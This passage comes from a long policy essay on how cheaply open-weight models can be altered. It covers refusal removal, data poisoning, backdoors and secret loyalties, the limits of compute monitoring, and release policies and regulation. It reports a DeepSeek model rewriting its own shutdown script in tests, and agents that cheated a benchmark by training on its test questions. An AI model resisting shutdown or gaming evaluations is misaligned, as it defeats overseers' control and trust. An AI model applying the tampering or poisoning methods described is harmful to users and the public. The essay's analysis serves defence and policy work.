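The researchers seem to have checked the score every ten steps, so the undefended model may have passed 60 percent sooner and the multiples may be somewhat low. The most strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues took 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 it withstood in its developers' tests. The two results are hard to compare. The filtered model started at 41 percent here, which suggests that Rosati and colleagues used the standard questions without removing the guessable ones.

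If removing a safeguard costs $10, the best of these defences raises the cost to $66. A defence that multiplied the cost by 100 would raise it to $1,000, but nobody has demonstrated one in an independent test. A cost of $1,000 would deter someone merely curious, but a small company or a criminal group could easily afford it. OpenAI's worst-case test assumed an attacker with a million dollars for compute, and deterring that attacker would take a multiplier of about 100,000. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence confirmed by independent testers resists several hundred training steps. They doubt that resisting even thousands would be a meaningful barrier, because running that many may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

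The cost of altering a model also has to deter everyone, because one person who pays it can publish the altered model. If a thousand people download a model that cost $1,000 to alter, the cost is a dollar per download. Training therefore seems to make a practical difference only if it makes alteration at least thousands of times more expensive, and even then it would help mainly with models that few people have both the money and the motive to attack.

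Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe's rating, which may certify only that the safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Breaking a defence can also take skill as well as money. Some of the original attacks on TAR failed in some runs, and making them reliable required understanding why the defence worked. Rosati and colleagues expect that a high training cost would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state.

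This is a reasonable argument for delay, but the comparison with a safe is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody is alerted when a stranger fine-tunes a downloaded model. A safe that holds for fifteen minutes is useful if an alarm brings someone within ten. Skill, like money, is a weak barrier because one expert can publish settings that work.

Defences against modification work better when safeguards are weakened by accident than when they are attacked deliberately. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data may weaken the safeguards, but it won't search for a way round them. Hossain and colleagues found that one defence, a variant of circuit breaking, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After deliberate attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without the defence.

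## Who could tamper with a model, and what limits them

An attack takes little compute, so the main limit on most attackers is access to the weights or the training data, followed by skill, data or hardware. The table compares five kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Compute needed | Main obstacle | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | nothing to $200 to remove refusals; more than $50 to restore filtered knowledge | hardware to run a large model; data and expertise to add skills | usually nobody |
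| A thief of closed weights | the same, after the theft | breaking in, then finding enough hardware | the developer, during the theft |
| A supplier of training data | almost none, because the developer pays | getting documents past the filters | the developer, by screening the data |
| An insider with access to training | about $65 for a narrow loyalty | hiding the change and making it last | colleagues, or anyone who checks logs and weights |
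| A distributor of altered copies | one edit, then the cost of hosting | attracting users | hosting platforms, customers and outside researchers |

Someone who downloads open weights is the hardest of these attackers to detect. An altered model can run on a private computer without an internet connection, so its developer never learns what people ask it, as WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains. Someone who steals closed weights is in much the same position, but must first break into a guarded network.

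Several people, sometimes in different countries, often handle an open-weight model before it reaches a user. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could add a backdoor, and that it would be hard to tell who did it. A distributor of uncensored copies is well placed to do this, because people who download those copies already expect them to behave differently from the original.

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider governments the most likely to tamper secretly with a leading model, and insiders moderately likely. They think that terrorists might try but would probably do it crudely, and that financial criminals would make more money from ransomware. This ranking applies to secret changes in models that other people rely on. But criminals have obvious uses for an open model without refusals, as the malicious programs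 that 10a Labs found suggest.

There are few known cases of outsiders poisoning a commercial model's training data. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Chatbots sometimes cite these sites when they search the web, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed a model through its training. A stronger case is Grok 4, which xAI trained on posts from the social network X. The posts included so many jailbreak prompts by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator that mentioning the name alone switched off the model's safeguards. Banerjee regards this as an accident. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a deliberate attack by Pliny on DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories, but Banerjee writes in a post that there is no evidence that Pliny has poisoned repositories, so that case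 is doubtful.

### From secrecy to integrity

Information security distinguishes keeping a system secret from protecting its integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes. A thief who copies a model's weights breaks secrecy but leaves the original unchanged, while an insider who secretly fine-tunes the original breaks its integrity. Banerjee points out that the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but that no equivalent exists for integrity.

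Some unauthorised changes are easy to detect. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the model gets worse at predicting text, and the developer can see this by comparing it with saved copies. Careful fine-tuning leaves much less evidence. Lamerton and Roger penalised their loyal models during training for behaving differently from the original in ordinary conversations. After training, the models' average KL divergence from the original in such conversations was below 0.006, where zero means identical predictions.

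Compute records would reveal little about tampering either. Training the largest loyal model took an estimated 22 processor-hours. A cluster of 16,384 processors, the size Meta used for Llama 3, does about 18,000 times that much work in a day.

An insider may not have to touch the main training run. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers a company that tests its finished models but does not reliably prevent anyone from replacing them. The insider could fine-tune a separate, untested copy and replace the approved model with it. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are in this position. Preventing the swap is a problem for ordinary computer security, since better machine-learning techniques can't do it.

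If a company prevents swaps, the attacker has to get poisoned data into the training run. Forethought expects that testing the finished model alone would not reliably catch this. It thinks defenders would have a strong advantage if the company also kept a tamper-proof record of everything the model was trained on.

### What compute monitoring would miss

Rules based on compute are designed to catch very large training runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP.

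The fine-tuning run in the worked example takes 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP, about 16 million times less than the European threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover this run would be impractical, because it would also cover almost every half-hour job on an H100, which performs 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at the speed assumed earlier.

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions that training thresholds depend on: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models that people can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Altering an open-weight model breaks the second condition, because the altered model keeps the abilities it gained from the developer's training compute.

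Limits on unmonitored hardware have the same weakness. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the most restrictive proposal in the literature would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the work divided perfectly among them, 16 H100s could finish the worked example in under two minutes and the loyalty training in about an hour and a half.

Physical monitoring is also better at finding large runs than small ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a building's electricity use. In a large run, thousands of processors pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.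 But the run it looked for accounted for 90 percent of the peak computing power. Four fine-tuning jobs shared another 5 percent, and the researchers treated them as background noise.

Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent processors, as several proposals in Ansari's review recommend. That would help investigators after an incident. The companies would find it harder to tell whether a half-hour job had removed a model's refusals or taught it to summarise invoices.

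### What developers could check instead

A developer can detect unauthorised changes to its own models without measuring compute. One method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so a tiny edit is as easy to detect as a large one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this and several other checks:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
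|---|---|---|
| Comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version | a swap or an edit after approval | anything wrong with the approved version |
| Keeping a tamper-proof log of training data | data that someone added secretly | poisoned data that looks harmless |
| Planting known bad documents to test the data filter | a filter that someone has weakened | poison of an unfamiliar kind |
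| Requiring several people to approve a release | an insider acting alone | executives who can override the rule |

Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights change with every update and there is no approved version to compare them with. An auditor would need to repeat the updates and get exactly the same results, which current training software does not guarantee. Saving a full copy at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. A million copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per weight, would fill 140 petabytes. Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, but these still take far too much computation for large models.

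Filtering the training data gives more protection than one might expect from its error rate. If a filter removes 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. By the earlier estimate, an attacker planting them through web comments would then need roughly 6.3 million comments instead of 6,300. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate, since they calculate that 250,000 documents would still be only about 0.0003 percent of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, but the attacker's work depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the dataset.

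This calculation assumes that the filter can recognise the poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. A reliable log would still help, because the developer could search it again after discovering the behaviour. Banerjee also suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. Just reading the data would take about a third of the compute used for pretraining, which would cost more than $4 million for the 70-billion-parameter example.

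### Secret loyalties

The most serious integrity attack would give a widely used model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty as advancing a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who run, audit or use the model. This actor, the principal, could be a government or an executive at an AI company. Loyalties vary in how often they are active and how freely the model can choose what to do. The Qwen models described earlier had a narrow loyalty, since they only encouraged certain extremists to help one politician.

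In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) gives three conditions for a loyalty to cause a catastrophe. Training must produce the loyalty the attacker intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. Banerjee thinks the first condition is already met or nearly so, citing the Qwen experiments among others. That reading is generous, because the Qwen models were quite unreliable in improvised conversations. The second condition depends on whether models improve at hiding their aims faster than researchers improve at detecting them.

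Banerjee expects models to meet the third condition once they can carry out AI research by themselves. A loyal model could then train its successors to share the loyalty without the attacker intervening again. Banerjee worries most about governments and company leaders. Leaders have access to the training systems and may be able to bypass the monitoring. The attacker would probably tell an automated researcher to do the technical work, and would also have to make the loyalty survive any later training.

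*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that emerge unintentionally from training. A loyalty must be to someone, and few people are plausible candidates. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names to test, or up to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training.

In Lamerton and Roger's audits, no attempt exposed a model's loyalty unless the auditors knew the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation activated it. The auditors tried five ways of questioning each model, with 30 attempts at each. When they knew the name, direct questioning worked in 10 to 17 percent of attempts on the three main models. At those rates, testing 25 names would take few resources and would probably succeed. But none of the 150 attempts worked on the model with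 the most diluted training data, so passing such a test would not show that a model was safe.

Access to the model's weights and training data may help auditors more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model did not. Most outside auditors can also only question the model.

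Other advantages depend on the attacker being identifiable. If a company catches an employee planting a loyalty in a model, it can dismiss them and retrain the model with more confidence. Catching one misaligned model, by contrast, does not remove the cause of misalignment. Dismissal works less well against a foreign intelligence service, which can try again through someone else. Banerjee also suggests monitoring employees' instructions to automated researchers, since an attacker would have to explain the task in fairly plain language. An insider who ran the fine-tuning personally would leave no instructions to monitor.

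Banerjee thinks defenders might also learn to recognise a loyalty by planting similar ones in test models. They could compare models from rival companies, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them. That comparison would lose its value if one company moved far ahead of its rivals, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

### Whether cheap tampering is dangerous

Altering a model takes little compute, but someone still has to run the altered model for it to do harm. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes if each were compressed to 4 bits. Holding it in memory would take 18 H100s, which would cost $54 an hour at the price assumed earlier. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Smaller models can run on a home computer but generally contain less knowledge.

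Users don't need their own hardware to run an altered model if someone else hosts it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that someone in a permissive country could run an altered frontier model and sell access to anyone with an account. Businesses already offer something similar. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the start-up Abliteration, which removed most refusals from GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release. The company says its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so in this case the distributor chose which safeguards to keep.

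Users may also get harmful help without altering the model. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to terrorism-related requests. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. The testers asked each question only once and used no jailbreaks. When they changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Tampering still made a large difference, as two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

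Sometimes a model is limited by its ability rather than its refusals. British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so removing those safeguards would probably have added little to its score.

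Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient at what they already do without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. *Guardrails Under Test* largely accepts this reasoning but says that a model without refusals, running on private hardware, is that kind of tool. It keeps no records for a company to inspect, and no company can withdraw it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use altered models, but it doesn't show how much more harm they could do with them. The clearest advantage of tampering may be privacy, since even when a closed model gives harmful help, the company running it can record the conversation and ban the user.

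### Whether AI agents supply the missing skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the main concern. AI agents that write code could supply some of the skill. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested this for ordinary post-training by giving agents a pretrained model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, which would cost about $30. The best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers.

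Agents could do better than the developers on narrow tasks. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools, higher than the official version. Others cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of making one.

The agents in that test date from early 2026, and later work has improved on their results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reviews systems that helped agents search for data and organise their experiments. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that developers can train the skill into a model directly.

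This is only indirect evidence about tampering, because the agents were trying to make models more useful. Agents would add little to removing refusals, which already takes a single command. They could help more with teaching a model a specialised skill or a reliable loyalty, which requires assembling data and learning from failed runs. An agent with safeguards might refuse to help, but an attacker could use an open-weight agent with its refusals already removed.

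### Repairing a model

Fine-tuning takes little compute, which also helps defenders, who can correct a flaw without repeating pretraining. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents can design some of these corrections. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce problems such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, their best method worked better than ideas from experienced human researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. The method preserved the abilities that Anthropic measured, but Anthropic warns that it may have damaged others and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

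A defender usually has to know what to repair, as the researchers who weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Forethought proposes an experiment for cases in which the trigger is unknown. The defender would plant ten other passwords, train the model to ignore them, and see whether it also stopped responding to the attacker's password.

A company that keeps its weights private can repair the version everyone uses, but the developer of an open model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A corrected release would protect businesses that install it, but an attacker could undo the repair or keep using an older copy.

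## Decisions and rules on releasing weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to settle most safety questions beforehand. Advocates of caution argue that people can remove the safeguards in open weights for a few dollars and that nobody can undo a release. If both claims are true, a developer should judge a model by what it can do once someone has altered it.

Thinking Machines and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have both based release policies partly on this reasoning. Lawmakers have instead focused mostly on when someone who modifies a model takes on the legal duties of the company that made it.

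### How well the argument holds up

The evidence that a safeguard can be removed with little compute is strong for trained refusals and weaker for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. A developer can reasonably count careful filtering as protection that remains after the weights are released, but should count a trained refusal as protection only against people who don't try to remove it.

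A company cannot recall weights it has released, but what the model can do in practice still changes. Software companies patch the flaws that a model could exploit, which makes an old model less dangerous. But people also find ways to make the same weights more capable, for example by teaching the model to use new tools. The result of a safety test can therefore come to overstate or understate the danger, and only a company that kept the weights private can respond by restricting the model.

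Keeping weights private, by contrast, is easy to undo. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve, and the company can publish it then. This favours waiting when the evidence is unclear. But people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime, and if a competitor publishes an equally capable one a month later, the delay gives at most one extra month to improve defences.

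Even if both claims hold, a developer would only know what to measure. It would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable and how much effort to put into altering its own model. Deleting the refusal direction from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5, while in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on compute. A model could be fairly harmless after the first kind of alteration but dangerous after the second.

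The simplest attack takes little compute, so developers have little excuse for not trying it. A developer can remove the refusals with as little compute as an outsider would need, then run its existing tests on the edited copy. Tests of the unedited model are still worth running, because many businesses will use it without changes and need to know how it behaves.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

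OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compare a new model with models that already exist. The quantity they are trying to estimate is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it

Suppose a criminal can already download a model that writes working malware and refuses nothing. Publishing a second model of equal ability adds little to what the criminal can do, so its marginal risk is low even though the model is dangerous. This is a sensible way to reason about a single release, because holding back the second model would deprive honest users of it while barely hindering the criminal.

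The trouble comes when developers apply the same reasoning repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Say that a developer may publish a model if it exceeds the best available one by no more than 5 percent on some measure of dangerous ability. After n releases, the best available model scores

1.05^n

times as high as the first, which is more than double after fifteen releases. Nobody has broken the rule at any point. Imprecise tests make this worse, since a developer whose tests can't detect a 5 percent difference can honestly report each time that its model adds nothing.

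One remedy is a fixed limit, such as a level of ability at which no developer publishes weights, whatever other models are available. Another is to compare every model with those available on a fixed date. Under either rule, a developer would eventually have to withhold the weights of a model weaker than ones anyone can download. That is hard to justify to the developer's customers and probably does little for safety.

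A model can also add risk without being more capable than its predecessors if it is easier to use. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has about a trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, and Inkling-Small has 276 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, Inkling fills about 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven H100s to hold it in memory, at $21 an hour in total using the price assumed earlier. Inkling-Small fills 138 gigabytes and needs at least two, at $6 an hour. If both had the same dangerous abilities, Inkling-Small would make them available to more people.

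### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. It did not treat a finding of no added risk from the model's capabilities as sufficient. It also asked whether Inkling's accessibility, its ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use.

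The company ran three kinds of test. Its internal evaluations covered dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. The evaluations also covered direct requests for harmful content, tasks in which the model uses software tools, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking innocent ones in 17 languages. Both Inkling models scored in line with other open-weight models.

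Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out abilities related to weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Most of the laboratory releases described so far had less outside scrutiny, but each subject still had only one outside check. If FAR.AI had made a mistake on weapons, for example, the other three would not have caught it.

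In the third kind of test, the most directly relevant to tampering that takes little compute, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines concluded from all three kinds of test that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

That conclusion is relative to the models already in circulation, so it is only as reassuring as they are. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling is not among the most capable models, which made the decision easier than it will be for a model that leads the field. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells a fine-tuning service and Inkling is an obvious model to offer on it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus. These are reasons to want outsiders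 to repeat the fine-tuning study too, although they do not suggest that the tests were poor.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company approves online services and downloadable weights separately, so a model may be approved for one but not the other. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it rates each model on four subjects: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The ratings are separate because a model that is unremarkable overall could still lead in one subject.

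| Tier | How the model compares on a given risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | weaker than the strongest open-weight model | ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | equals or beats the strongest open-weight model, but trails the leading closed ones | red-line analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | equals or beats the leading closed models | committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

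A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek is not willing to reach. For L2 models, the company says it will prefer mitigations that still work after release and will consider releasing them in phases.

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it tests the model without service-level safeguards, which are filters that run on its own servers and don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without such filters and 12 percent with them.

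DeepSeek's tests without filters leave in place the refusals trained into the weights, but a user can remove those refusals for a few dollars. TechNode, ChinaTechNews and the fullest account, by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describe the tests without filters, but none mentions a test of a fine-tuned or edited version. If DeepSeek runs no such test, its policy covers the model as released but not the modified versions that some users will make.

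Part of the gap may close in practice. According to 程, DeepSeek evaluates what a model is able to do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available mitigations bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Testers can also assess what an altered model is able to do if they measure ability in ways that refusals don't affect. Tests of a model's tendencies are a poor guide for open weights, at least for deliberate misuse, because tendencies are what fine-tuning can change with the least compute.

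A model's tier can also change while its abilities stay the same. It can start in L3, fall to L2 when closed models improve, and fall to L1 when someone publishes a stronger open model. The move to L1 makes sense on marginal-risk grounds, since anyone who wants the dangerous ability can already download it. The move from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. A better closed model doesn't give attackers anything they can use unobserved, so publishing the older model's weights may be no safer than before.

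DeepSeek has two protections against this drift. Its assessors record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, and the red lines are meant to apply regardless of what other models can do. It is unclear how firm the red lines are. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and teams. Outsiders will see the stated reasons for each release but may not be able to check how close a model came to a red line.

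### What staged release can still reverse

Both companies see staged release as a way to learn about a model before the irreversible step. The developer widens access gradually and stops if something goes wrong. Thinking Machines lists monitored access over the internet, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders as possible stages. How much a developer can take back differs a good deal between them:

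| Stage | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored online access | change the filters, ban users, withdraw the model | harmful answers already given, and other models trained on its outputs |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | inspect the training data, delete altered versions | the same |
| Weights lent to vetted organisations | demand that they delete their copies | a leak, or a copy that someone kept |
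| Public weights | publish a corrected version | any copy already downloaded |

The first stage is the safest, but the developer learns the least about tampering from it. People who can only send text to a model can't edit its weights, so a year without incidents online would be weak evidence about what happens after release. Hosted fine-tuning is more informative because customers alter the model while the developer can watch. It carries some risk, because a few harmful examples can get past moderation in a mostly harmless training set, as they did with GPT-4o. But the altered version stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can delete it.

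Staged release works best when the developer decides in advance what evidence would stop it. Without that decision, the stages only delay the launch. Thinking Machines points out that defenders who get access too late will be preparing for an outdated model. It also concedes that, whatever the schedule, each group of defenders who gain access adds to the number of people who could misuse the model.

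The stages of a staged release can be short. When Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026, it only previewed the smaller model, Inkling-Small, and held back its weights until it had finished testing. It had released them by 31 July. Two weeks is enough time to run a set of evaluations, but not to find out how criminals might use the larger model.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese companies accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Some officials were reportedly also considering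 banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter against restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signers. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open models. A company can oppose a ban and still worry about the strongest models, but OpenAI's emphasis changed quickly.

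Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices. It says they also let companies keep their data to themselves and avoid dependence on one supplier, and let outsiders examine the models, find flaws and develop safeguards. Its signers add that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models are not automatically safe because they can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders don't see.

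Research is a very strong reason to release weights. Outsiders found the refusal direction, measured how few examples undo safety training and broke most of the proposed defences because they had weights to work with. Much less would be known about tampering if every model had been closed. Inkling is an example of how release can also help competition. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data generated by an earlier Kimi model in the last phase of Inkling's training. It could not have built on that work in the same way if Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had kept the model private.

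The argument about defence is weaker. Microsoft and the other signers concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They then argue that wide access helps defenders, but this depends on how quickly defenders can act. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes fix it the same day, although many systems stay unpatched for much longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave biology as a counterexample in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well.

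Defenders can also get strong models through vetted access to closed ones, but that would serve large security companies better than a small hospital or a government that American companies don't trust. So releasing weights probably helps some defenders who would otherwise have no strong model, but this doesn't show that it helps defence more than attack.

Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. He did not ask for a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not address the threat, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also mentioned research on training models in removable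 modules as a possible way to make open weights safer.

Critics saw this as self-interested. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, and closed-model companies would benefit from scrutiny that falls mainly on their open competitors. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. Some signers also had commercial reasons. Replit, for instance, sells software built on AI models, and its president, Michele Catasta, condemned a possible ban in an interview for Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). These motives are a poor guide to whether either side's arguments are right.

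Neither camp wants a ban, but they disagree about the burden of proof. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model is too dangerous. If a company can withdraw a model, waiting for harm and then reacting may be good enough. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so evidence of harm would come too late to correct the release and could only guide decisions about later models. This favours testing before release for the few models near the limits of what has been published, but gives no reason to burden the rest.

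Enforcement is the weak point of Amodei's proposal, as he partly acknowledges. A test that only American law requires would not bind Moonshot, and a model published in one country can be downloaded in any other. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. DeepSeek's policy, published four months later, is some evidence that a Chinese developer will agree to test before release, though it is voluntary and DeepSeek can change it.

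### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. The duties include documenting the model, summarising its training data and having a copyright policy. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider.

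The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is hard to judge, so the Commission added an indicative criterion based on compute. A modifier generally becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

For the 70-billion-parameter example, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Its small fine-tuning run used 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP, so it would have to be more than three million times larger to reach the threshold. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of one of the Act's general thresholds, which is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk.

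The Commission chose this threshold because it expects a model to have changed significantly by the time someone has used that much compute to modify it. It did not want everyone who modifies a model to count as a new provider. That is reasonable for cases such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise its records. The hospital has not made a new general-purpose model, and asking it to document the original developer's training data would be pointless. A modifier who does reach the threshold has duties only for the modification. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach it at first.

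No form of tampering described so far comes near it:

| Modification | Share of the original training compute | Increase needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 1,000 samples | 1/10,000,000 | 3.3 million times |
| Secret loyalty in Qwen2.5-32B (estimate) | 1/110,000 | 37,000 times |
| Fine-tuning a filtered model on biology papers | 1/1,800 | 600 times |
| A million dollars of compute, spent on the 70-billion-parameter example | 1/13 | 4.4 times |

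The last row uses the speed and price assumed earlier. Even the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test could spend the whole budget on such a model without becoming its provider.

Using a ratio also produces odd results as models grow. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below a third of the original compute. A company that trained a new model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so ordinary fine-tuning would have to cover about 15 trillion tokens to reach one third, as much text as Llama 3 was trained on in total.

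The compute criterion and the significant-change test can give different results for the same edit. Removing a model's refusals hardly changes its generality or capabilities, but it may well change the systemic risk if the model is powerful enough. A regulator could argue that a half-hour edit meets the significant-change test, since the compute criterion is only indicative. Anyone defending the edit would reply that the Commission set the threshold at a third of the training compute to spare people who make small changes. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, so the EU's courts would make the final decision.

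Lowering the fraction enough to catch such an edit would also classify nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes as a provider. The fraction measures how much of a model is the modifier's own work, which makes it a fair basis for dividing up paperwork but almost useless for judging danger.

Under the Act, protection against dangerous alterations therefore has to come mainly from the original developer. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights, and a serious assessment of an open model would have to include what others can do to it. But the 70-billion-parameter example falls just below the 10^25 threshold, so its developer would not automatically have this duty. Someone who alters a model at home and never shares it does not become a provider, however much compute they use, because the duties depend on putting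 a model on the market.

### American rules on modified models

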